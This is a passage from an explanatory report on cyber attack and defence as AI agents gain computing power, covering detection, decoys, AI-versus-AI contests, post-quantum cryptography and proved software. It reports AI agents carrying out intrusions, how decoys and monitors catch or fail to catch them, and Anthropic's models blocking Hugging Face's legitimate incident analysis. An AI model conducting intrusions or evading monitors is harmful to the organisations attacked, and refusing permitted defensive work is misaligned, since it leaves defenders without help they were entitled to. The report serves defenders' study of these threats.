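Dividing a network into zones is one way to remove paths. If 1,000 machines can all connect to one another, they form nearly 500,000 connected pairs. Splitting them into ten zones of 100, with one controlled connection between each pair of zones, reduces this to about 49,500. The Cloud Security Alliance says that this redesign often takes years in a large organisation and that forgotten exceptions can reopen paths the defender thought were closed. It therefore recommends testing the divisions continually.

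## Detection, decoys and speed inside a network

Lohn's models of layered defence take the chance of catching an intruder as given. In practice, that chance depends on what the defender can see and how soon someone acts on it.

### What a defender sees

Computers on a company network record logins, the programs people start and the connections between machines. Security software compares these records with known attack patterns and with each account's usual behaviour. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and opens a few files leaves much the same records as the employee who owns the account. The intruder becomes visible by doing something the employee would not do, such as trying to log in to forty servers in a minute. Even then, the alarm joins a queue of mostly false alarms, and somebody has to work out which ones matter.

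Acting quickly makes an intruder easier to detect. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents carried out 17,600 actions within four days, or about one every 20 seconds. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that this volume led to their detection. He writes that Hugging Face detected them almost at once with the help of its own AI agents, but the four days of activity suggest that it did not stop them immediately.

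Maschmeyer describes a trade-off between speed, intensity (how large an effect an operation has) and control. An operator who gains in one usually loses in the others. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for a year gives up speed to avoid discovery. Extortionists who encrypt a company's files can move faster because they will tell the victim about the attack anyway.

Very large computing power makes it easier for an attacker to work slowly. A human team that spends months on one network has less time for others, while an operator with 10,000 agents can have each one take a few careful steps a day in a different network. Computing power is less help in finding out whether an alarm has gone off. An agent can see at once whether an exploit worked, but it can't see the defender's alarms. A rich attacker could buy the victim's security software and rehearse on a copy until nothing triggered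 an alarm, but the copy would lack the victim's own settings and records of normal behaviour.

### Maschmeyer's case for defenders

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI will strengthen defence because attackers have to deceive and defenders have to detect. Language models are good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data but worse at original, deceptive behaviour, because they tend to reproduce patterns from their training. Automation therefore makes attacks quicker and cheaper but not much more likely to succeed, while it makes defence faster and more accurate.

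He expects this "Automation Gap" to widen as the stakes rise. Organisations with a lot to lose tend to have large networks, which give a detection model more data to learn from. Breaking into them unnoticed also takes the most cunning.

Maschmeyer tests the argument on recent cases. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude for 80% to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, but only a few succeeded. The AI agents relied almost entirely on well-known tools, which well-equipped defenders can recognise, and sometimes made up passwords. In early 2026 a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government. The group had to guide the models with more than 1,000 instructions, and a month earlier human hackers had stolen more than 15 times as much data from the same government without AI.

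These cases are weak evidence of AI attackers' future limits, because the models have since improved. The two models that solved Zero Energy built and repaired their own tools, so a lack of originality may not be a lasting limit. The evidence on concealment is stronger. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had barely improved at evading detection. Anthropic reports that when its models made unintended intrusions during security tests, they never tried to hide the evidence, but nobody had asked them to hide it.

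The other half of the argument, that AI detects attacks well, is more doubtful. Security Today (2026) describes a test by Simbian, a security company, in which 11 models searched realistic network records for traces of attacks. None passed, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. It found only 25% of the evidence for collection, the stage at which an intruder gathers the data to steal.

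Simbian's explanation is that an attacker has a clear sign of success, such as gaining control of a machine. AISI gives the same reason for thinking that extra computing power helps with hacking. A defender's agent reading records that show nothing unusual has no similar sign that it has missed something. If this explanation is right, a thousandfold increase in computing power on both sides could improve attacks more than it improves detection.

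### Attackers who don't need to hide

Jason Healey, a security scholar at Columbia University, thinks Maschmeyer's argument fits only some attacks. In January 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer, which did nothing to hide, scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes and infected nearly every vulnerable machine. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects flaws found by AI to bring back attacks of this kind, in which the attacker wants to hit many victims at once and doesn't much care who they are.

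He agrees with Maschmeyer that long, precise spying on determined defenders will remain difficult. They differ mainly over which attacks will matter most in the next few years. Maschmeyer himself expects a period in which attackers take advantage of defenders who are slow to adopt AI.

An intruder may finish attacking a network before anyone responds. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that a person used AI to breach a company network autonomously in under ten hours. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that responded, estimated that several human attackers would have needed about two weeks. An attack that starts on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning. Philippa Cogswell of Palo Alto Networks says that responders who must make critical decisions with incomplete evidence suffer burnout and "decision paralysis".

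Most organisations are badly placed for such a race. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes companies that depend on old software and have too few security staff. AI safeguards can also block defenders' requests. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the break-in it had suffered, the models blocked the requests, and the company had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

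### Slowing the intruder down

Defenders can also set up the network to slow attackers down. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a policy brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists several ways. A system can lock an account after a few wrong passwords, limit the speed of suspicious connections, or ask a person to confirm before anyone deletes or encrypts critical files. Lohn thinks such measures can limit what attackers gain from AI without hindering defenders.

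Suppose a company allows five wrong passwords per account every 15 minutes. An attacker can make 480 guesses a day at one account, whether it has one processor or a million. Extra agents could make 4.8 million guesses a day by spreading them across 10,000 accounts. The company therefore also needs a limit on failed logins across the whole network.

Requiring human confirmation slows a fast intruder more than any other measure, because more computing power doesn't make a manager answer the phone sooner. But it delays urgent legitimate work, and an intruder could try to deceive the person who confirms. Lohn warns that an unreliable defensive change can do the damage it was supposed to prevent, and he calls a defensive advantage "far from guaranteed".

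### AI attackers against AI defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compared attack and defence in a live competition. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had 15 minutes to protect its own and break into the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine from the start, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. The 23 matches produced 46 team results.

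| Result | Teams out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept all services running and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looked significantly better than attack when success meant only patching a flaw. When defenders also had to keep their services running, neither side had a statistically significant advantage, because the defending agents often broke the machine by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

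The sample was too small to show that attack and defence were equal. Under the strictest definition of defence, the results fit anything from a 4-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers. That definition also counts a team as failing if it patched nothing, even when nobody broke in. Attackers failed to break into 33 of the 46 machines within the 15 minutes.

Alias Robotics, the company that led the study, makes the agent software that both sides used. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes its researchers' follow-up, which ran longer contests on larger simulated networks. Without a defender, the AI attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals, depending on the network. Against AI defenders that could repair machines and respond during the attack, it achieved between 0% and 55%. On one military-style network, it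 took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a simulated company network, a defender slowed it to a third of its undefended speed and cut the number of machines it took over by 45%.

A smaller defending model detected the attacker on that company network ten times faster than the leading model. Early detection did not help, because the smaller model failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

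Other tests give different results for how well AI intruders do once they are inside a network. According to The Straits Times, the Singapore security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models in a study released in August 2026. All ten broke into its test system, which Ensign called a trivial task, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consulting company Booz Allen on a defended network. Given one stolen employee login, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt. Ensign's result therefore seems to show a limit of many current models that the strongest have already passed.

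### Decoys

A decoy is a file, password or machine that has no real use. Employees have no reason to touch it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Decoys are especially useful against an attacker with large computing power, because the attacker can't rehearse against a fake password that exists in only one company's network.

The security company Horizon3 tested whether AI attackers fall for decoys. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises the study, by Prinos, Brush and Denton. The researchers showed 21 models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web-server records, and asked which items they would attack. The models chose decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study. When a model identified an item as a trap in its reasoning, it chose that item anyway 73% of the time.

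Human testers who saw a decoy were 22% less likely to go after a genuine weakness. The AI models showed no significant effect and usually attacked both the decoy and the real weakness. A decoy can reveal an AI intruder, but the defender still has to stop it.

The security commentator hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a single question about the earliest stage of an attack, without tools or memory. An agent working through a real network might be more careful, or might have more chances to make a mistake.

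Horizon3, Ensign and Tracebit all sell security products or services, so they benefit if companies worry about AI attackers. Tracebit (2026), which sells decoys, admits its bias. It argues that a defender pays for a decoy once, while an attacking agent keeps spending tokens on it. The extra tokens would matter little to an operator with very large computing power, but the decoy would still set off an alarm. In Tracebit's July 2026 tests, no agent completed an attack without triggering at least one decoy alarm.

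Independent studies are smaller and less enthusiastic about decoys. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University, presents decoys and endless loops that exploit weaknesses in language models, such as their limited memory. *Optional Traps*, by the independent researcher Ghifiardi (2026), compares decoys with ordinary repairs. A page in the test system leaked a real password-like key, and a small AI model used it to steal protected records in all 20 runs. Removing the leak stopped the theft in all 20. Replacing the real key with a fake one also stopped it every time, and in 19 runs the model used the fake key, which caused the system to cut it off.

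In this experiment, the repair alone stopped the attacker, and the decoy added a way to identify them. In earlier trials, where decoys sat beside the real leak, a somewhat larger model ignored them and went straight for the real key, so a decoy has to be placed where an intruder needs to look.

### Whether intruders stay hidden for less time

Experiments on test networks can't show whether attackers or defenders are winning overall. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) collects indicators from security companies' data on real attacks and software.

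| Indicator | Change | Points to an advantage for |
|---|---|---|
| Time an intruder stays undetected | From over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen in 2025 | Defenders |
| Time to fix serious flaws found in security tests | From 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024 | Defenders |
| Applications without any of the most critical kinds of web flaw | From 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 | Defenders |
| Time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack | From 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2023 | Unclear |
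| Reported incidents per quarter | 6.5 times as many as in 2008 | Attackers |
| Median loss per incident | 15 times as high as in 2008 | Attackers |

Healey and Jain see the shorter time between disclosure and attack as a good sign, because attackers may have to hurry when owners patch sooner. The shorter time could equally mean that attackers have become faster. The losses are harder to see as a good sign. Healey and Jain concluded that defenders had made real progress against intruders and flaws, but that the harm had not fallen.

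According to Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, intruders were staying undetected for less time. Extortion gangs, which announce themselves, could have caused the drop, but Healey and Jain still find it after allowing for them. More organisations were also discovering intruders themselves, although most still learned of them from outsiders.

The improvement has since stalled. Zero Hunt's *Mandiant Says Dwell Time Is 14 Days. UNMC's Was 858* notes that Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in its 2026 report. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) disclosed in April that someone had unauthorised access to one of its systems for 858 days. The median includes only intruders who were eventually found, so the true figure may be higher.

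This indicator will also become less reliable as AI intruders get faster. If an attacker steals everything in ten hours and leaves, the recorded time falls even though the defence has failed. Healey and Jain suggest aiming to detect intruders within 24 hours on average, which would be too late to stop the attack Palo Alto Networks described. A better measure would be the share of intruders that defenders stop before they reach their goal.

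Averages also hide opposite trends for large and small companies. Since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident in a given period, while small businesses have become twice as likely. That fits Maschmeyer's prediction that large organisations will gain most from automated defence and that attackers will turn to smaller ones. Most of the data comes from before AI agents could carry out whole intrusions, so it shows the balance between attackers and defenders before that change.

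### Models that avoid decoys

Decoys would be less useful if AI attackers learned to avoid them. Tracebit doubts that developers can train an excellent AI attacker that never takes bait, because attackers need curiosity to find real ways in. But Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found in *Rouxii* that AI attackers recognised 97% of decoys when told what decoys look like, compared with 19% otherwise.

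Tracebit had found that merely warning AI attackers about possible decoys sharply reduced their success. The two results may be compatible. A general warning gives an agent reason to distrust everything, including real openings, while a description of the telltale signs lets it avoid the fakes and carry on. If so, defenders should expect standard decoy programs to stop working against informed attackers. A fake password that a company's own staff put in an ordinary document would be harder to recognise, since nobody has published its telltale signs.

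### Defences that act without human approval

Automatic responses could remove the delay that favours fast attackers. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a system cut off an attacker within 303 milliseconds of the attacker logging in to a decoy, faster than any human could respond, while another user's requests continued normally. The obstacle is the harm done when the system cuts off the wrong user.

Suppose a company has 10 million login sessions a year, 12 of them by intruders. An AI monitor flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions, producing 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 830 is real. Three intruders succeed each year if a person has to approve cutting off a session, but only one does if the monitor acts alone. Each successful intrusion costs $500,000, so acting automatically avoids $1 million in losses a year.

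| Who is using it | What triggers a cut-off | Wrong cut-offs a year | Cost of each | Total cost | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office company | AI monitor | 10,000 | $40 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| Hospital | AI monitor | 10,000 | $500 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Hospital | Decoys only | 20 | $500 | $10,000 | $500,000 |

The office company should let the monitor act automatically, since a wrong cut-off loses only a little work. In a hospital of the same size, a wrong cut-off might interrupt treatment, and false alarms would do five times as much harm as the monitor prevents. The hospital does better to act automatically only on decoy alarms, even if this stops just one of the two extra intruders.

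With ten times as many intruders and the same success rates, the monitor would avoid $10 million in losses, and even the hospital would gain by letting it act. Attackers with very large computing power therefore push defenders towards automatic responses, even if the defenders' monitors are no more accurate.

Legitimate AI agents make false alarms more likely because they, and not only intruders, may touch decoys. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an AI agent with a valid key and a harmless task found the fake key, used it instead of the valid one and lost its access. Attackers could also set off alarms on purpose to make the defender's system shut out its own staff. Ghifiardi's system limited such damage by cutting off only the user who used the decoy, and only for 15 minutes.

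## Encryption and proved software

The barriers and alarms described so far become less effective as an attacker gains computing power. Two other defences, encryption and proved software, are based on mathematics, and extra computing power alone does very little against them. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Proved software has a mathematical proof that it can't misbehave in certain ways.

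### Guessing a key

AES, the standard cipher for files and internet traffic, often uses a key of 128 binary digits. There are $2^{128}$ such keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Suppose an attacker can try $10^{21}$ keys a second, roughly the rate at which all the world's Bitcoin miners together perform their own small calculations. Trying every key would take

$$\frac{3.4 \times 10^{38}}{10^{21}} = 3.4 \times 10^{17}\ \text{seconds}$$

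or nearly 11 billion years. A million times as many machines would still need about 11,000 years. A defender who worries about that can switch to a 256-bit key. AES then scrambles the data in 14 rounds instead of 10, so the defender does about 40% more work, while the attacker has $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ times as many keys to try. Each extra digit works like one of Lohn's barriers with a 50% failure rate, except that it costs almost nothing.

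Attackers therefore look for a way around the key. An expert said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, "Attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even bad cryptography." If a program derives the key from a password of eight lowercase letters, an attacker has only about 209 billion passwords to try. An intruder with an employee's login may not need the key, because the company's software decrypts files for anyone logged in as that employee.

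### What a new idea can do

The calculation assumes that nobody knows a quicker method than trying every key. That assumption is less safe for public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a key over the open internet and lets a software maker sign its updates. RSA, a public-key system from 1978, relies on multiplication of two large prime numbers being easy, while recovering them from the product seems to be hard.

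Take the number 8,051. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn finds a factor on the 23rd try. Someone who notices that 8,051 is $90^2 - 7^2$ can write down the answer immediately:

$$(90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97$$

This trick also works on numbers hundreds of digits long if their two primes are close enough together, while no number of machines could finish the divisions for numbers that long. RSA software avoids such primes, but nobody has proved that no better trick exists for the other numbers.

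In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way to factor large numbers on quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster. None is yet large enough to threaten encryption keys in real use. Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) describes how Oded Regev of New York University improved on Shor's method, so that the number of quantum operations needed grows more slowly as the number being factored gets larger. Experts had worked on the problem for almost three decades without finding this improvement, and Shor said he would have expected any algorithm built on Regev's outline to fail.

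An operator with very large computing power can't guess keys, but could run a great many AI mathematicians to look for ideas like these. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two such finds by Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model did most of the research itself, while people supplied direction, computing resources and checking. On a small version of HAWK that serves as a target for researchers, the attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. Without the idea, an attacker would have needed about 67 million times as many machines to match its speed.

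The model also improved on earlier attacks against a weakened AES with seven rounds instead of ten. Its attack needs the encrypted versions of $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, far more data than anyone has ever stored, and it does not work against the full cipher. Neither result affected a system in use.

### The lattice results

Because quantum computers might one day break RSA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Two of its main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that they use structured lattices, whose special algebraic properties make the software faster. The most practical attacks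 make almost no use of this structure. ML-KEM already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. The main one is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that its cost grows much more slowly than an exponential. For a lattice built from a fixed number of components, each of size $n$, the cost grows like

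$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

An attack can need very many operations even if the number grows slowly with $n$. The table illustrates this with invented formulas of the right general shapes, $2^{n/2}$ operations for an older attack and $2^{16(\log_2 n)^2}$ for a new one.

| Size $n$ | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1,024}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{2,048}$ | $2^{2,304}$ |
| 65,536 | $2^{32,768}$ | $2^{4,096}$ |

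The new attack is far more effective than older ones on enormous problems but useless on small ones. The actual standards use a small size, with $n$ fixed at 256. They make keys stronger by adding components instead of enlarging each one, so stronger keys are no closer to the sizes where the attack works well.

A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had received the results two weeks earlier. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest keys. Older attacks need much less computation, though they are also impractical. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far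 fewer resources.

This is not a guarantee. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will reach keys of practical size. Anthropic said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to News' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). But it reported no faster attack on mainstream lattice systems by ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG asked AI companies to publish failed attacks too, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. A cipher that has survived a very large AI search for weaknesses is more trustworthy than one that nobody has searched.

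### The findings that the laboratories withheld

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director's office and the US cybersecurity agency announced that AI companies had disclosed other findings affecting some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not identify the systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat, but expected criminals and hostile states to gain similar AI capabilities.

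NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published results. It urged organisations to speed up the move to them, and wants to reassess how long the older algorithms will stay safe. It plans to retire those algorithms sooner but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

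On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, have no connection to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access and are not publishing their methods. They also now plan to replace their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which suggests they take the problem seriously.

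Outsiders have had to guess which systems are weak. The NSA now recommends against some elliptic curves, the basis of a newer kind of public-key cryptography with shorter keys, but still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. From this, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, infers in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that an AI system has found an attack good enough to threaten those curves and has probably made no progress on factoring. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used curve. Their decision fits Bellovin's reading but doesn't confirm it. The people who know the details have promised secrecy, according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), so independent experts can't check the assurance that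 there is no immediate threat.

Two laboratories found weaknesses within months of each other, but their statement does not make clear whether the weaknesses were the same. If they were, another developer with a comparable model could probably find them too, and might not tell anyone.

### Why a broken cipher is harder to repair

A software maker can patch a flaw in its own program, but a weakness in a cipher's mathematics affects every program that uses the cipher, even if the program is correct. Both ends of a connection have to support a replacement cipher before either can use it. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says that many applications and devices carry their own copy of the cryptography, so an organisation has to update each one. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end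 of 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. By comparison, the software repairs that Synack measured took 38 days on average.

Some devices may never switch to a new signature algorithm, because the one a machine uses to check the maker's signature on its basic software is often built into its hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports an NSA warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could mean costly replacement later. Someone who could forge a maker's signature could also pass off malicious software as an update, so defenders have to replace a signature method before an attacker breaks it.

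Patching a program stops later intrusions through the flaw. Changing a cipher does nothing for messages that somebody recorded earlier, and the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. Data is at risk if

$$x + y > z$$

where $x$ is the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years needed to change ciphers and $z$ the years until someone can break the old one. Suppose a clinic's records must stay private for 20 years, the clinic needs five years to change ciphers, and the old cipher falls in 14 years. An eavesdropper who records a file today can read it six years too soon. A file sent just before the change becomes readable 11 years too soon.

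How much this matters depends on how long the secret must be kept. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, but he doesn't mind if someone reads his Amazon purchases in 75 years.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had an independent 5% chance of being broken by a new idea within ten years, the chance of both being broken would be 0.25%. But a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve protects less than it seems to, because a large enough quantum computer would break the curve, leaving only ML-KEM.

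Moving to new cryptography too quickly can introduce security flaws. *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026) reports the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's estimate that a quarter of the software libraries for ML-DSA would have severe flaws when first released. For two types of programming error, he demonstrated attacks that recover a working key in under a second on one laptop processor core. These attacks require no new mathematics, and an ordinary criminal could afford them. Even a sound cipher therefore needs software without such errors.

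### What a proof adds to a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, an exact description of what it must or must not do. Suppose a program stores a list of ten entries and lets a user ask for some of them by giving a starting position, $s$, counted from zero, and a number of entries, $m$. The specification is that the program never reads anything outside the list. The programmer writes this check:

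$$s + m \le 10$$

The check seems correct, since it accepts a request for five entries from position 5 and rejects a request for six. But the computer stores each number in 64 binary digits, and a sum too large to fit starts again from zero, like a car's mileage counter. If $s$ is $2^{64}-1$ and $m$ is 2, the computed sum is 1. The check passes, and the program reads memory it should not touch, which might hold someone's password.

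The program accepts $2^{128}$ different pairs of numbers, as many as there are AES keys, so nobody can test them all. Random tests would hit a harmful pair about once in $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ tries. An attempt to prove the check correct runs into the problem directly, because the proof needs $s+m$ to be the true sum and nothing guarantees that. The repaired version is

$$m \le 10 \quad\text{and}\quad s \le 10 - m$$

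If $m$ is at most 10, the subtraction can't wrap round. The condition on $s$ then ensures that the true sum is at most 10, so every entry the program reads is in the list. This new idea lets the defender check all $2^{128}$ cases at once, when testing them one by one would take an impossible number of machines.

For real programs, people write such arguments in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The author of the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any invalid step, including one made up by an AI model.

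### An operating-system core and a compiler

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel follows its specification for every possible input. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. The proof also rules out whole classes of error, such as reading outside a list. Testing had found 16 errors in the roughly 8,700 lines of code, and the proof work found another 144. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years. At that pace, proving the Linux kernel, with about 40 million lines, would take more than 90,000 person-years.

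DARPA later paid for a trial on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4 to keep its systems apart. Professional attackers started with control of a minor part, such as the camera software, and tried for six weeks to reach the essential systems, but failed.

CompCert, by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and other compilers on huge numbers of random programs and reported more than 325 bugs in total. The few they had found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover. After six processor-years of testing, they had found no case in which the proved parts translated a program wrongly. If the proof is correct, no amount of computing power would find an error of the kind it rules out.

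### Proofs written by AI

Little software comes with proofs because writing them takes so much work, as it did for seL4, and AI systems are now taking over that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in a system for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to write more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

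These tasks were mostly small, self-contained functions, nowhere near the size of seL4, but the figures are more than a year old. In November 2026, AI models wrote the Lean proofs for Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Biometric Update. Proofs about software are often less original than research mathematics, but they are much longer, and any change to the program can break them. AI agents seem well suited to this kind of patient work.

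Computing power is also more useful for proving software correct than for monitoring a network, because an agent writing a proof learns at once whether the checker accepts it. It can therefore try thousands of approaches, guided by the same clear feedback that helps AI hackers.

### What a proof leaves out

The specification can be wrong or incomplete. The program with the list meets its specification even if it shows one patient's records to another, because the specification covers only where the program reads. A program that refused every request would also meet it. If an AI system writes both the specification and the code, somebody still has to check that the specification describes what people want, and seL4's specification is nearly 5,000 lines long. Knodel (2026) makes a similar point about the lattice papers in *How to Respond*, that a correct proof does not necessarily establish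 the security consequences people draw from it.

Errors also occur where proved code interacts with parts of a system that have not been proved. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three distributed systems with proofs and found 16 bugs. These came from wrong assumptions about such things as the network and file storage, and from mistakes in specifications and verification tools. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

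A proof about software relies on assumptions about the hardware. Meltdown, a flaw that researchers announced in 2018, let programs on many processors read memory that the operating system had placed off limits. A proof that the operating system sets the limits correctly doesn't help if the processor fails to enforce them.

Attackers can also get in with stolen passwords. Proved software might have removed both flaws that the AI hacker used against the water company, but the password it found in a shared file would still have worked. If that password had been left there by an employee with access to the plans, the attacker could have opened them without a zero-day.

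Writing software in a memory-safe language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most programs that might misuse memory, takes less work than a full proof. This is close to one of Anderson's ways out of the statistical trap, a compiler that removes a whole class of bugs. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Most of the remaining flaws are logic errors, such as giving the wrong user access, which Rust does not prevent.

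AI could also translate old programs, and DARPA is funding research on converting C code to Rust automatically. But a translation has to preserve behaviour that other software depends on, sometimes including the mistakes, and the owner must be able to install it. Nobody is likely to rewrite the software in a refrigeration controller if its maker no longer issues patches or its source code has been lost.

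### Whether proofs bring defenders to saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain the advantage at saturation, but defenders may never reach that point by searching alone, because the last flaws are so hard to find. A proof that software has no flaws of a particular kind removes the need to search for them. If the proof is sound and the machine behaves as assumed, an attacker will find no flaws of that kind, however much computing power they have. Proof can give defenders the predicted advantage for small, stable and precisely specified software, such as an operating-system core, a cryptographic library or the part of a browser that reads image files, and AI is making that advantage easier to obtain.

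Software proofs do not cover whole organisations, which depend on people, passwords, hardware and old code. Defenders can still benefit considerably from a few proved parts if every intruder has to pass through them. A hospital may be unable to rewrite the software in an old scanner, but it can connect the scanner to the network through a small proved device that lets through only images in a fixed format. An attacker would then need an error that an image can trigger, a login that the device accepts, or a forgotten connection to the scanner.

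## What attack and defence cost, and who can pay

Sound encryption and proved software rule out some attacks at any price. Every other attack costs something, and a criminal who works for money will pay only if the likely return is higher. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, $G$ the attacker's gain from a success and $c$ the cost of the attempt. The attack is worth making if

$$pG > c$$

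Suppose a small firm would pay a thief $20,000 to get its files back, while a thief who got into a bank could take $10 million. Suppose also that an attack on either used to take several skilled people two weeks and cost $40,000. Nobody after money would have attacked the small firm, because even a successful attack would have lost $20,000. Attacking the bank would have been profitable on average if the chance of success was better than 1 in 250.

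GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168. At that price, the small firm is worth attacking if the chance of success is better than 1 in 119, and the bank is worth attacking if the chance is better than about 1 in 60,000. The change is worse for the small firm, whose safety now depends on its defences.

The $168 bought a success against a network with no security staff, so it is a poor guide to the cost of robbing a real bank. If the bank's defences stop all but one attempt in a million, a thief would spend $168 million on average to take $10 million. A bigger budget would only increase the loss. An operator with very large computing power might still attack if it wanted something other than money. A state, for example, might want the bank's customer records.

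Researchers have tested the profit condition on smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*, AI agents in a simulation reviewed 2,849 new contracts and found two unknown flaws. GPT-5 would have earned $3,694 at a cost of about $3,476, or $109 in profit per flaw. Because the margin was so thin, even a small fall in cost would have raised the profit sharply, and halving the cost would have made it about nine times as large. Smart contracts are an easy case for a thief, though, because a working exploit delivers the money directly.

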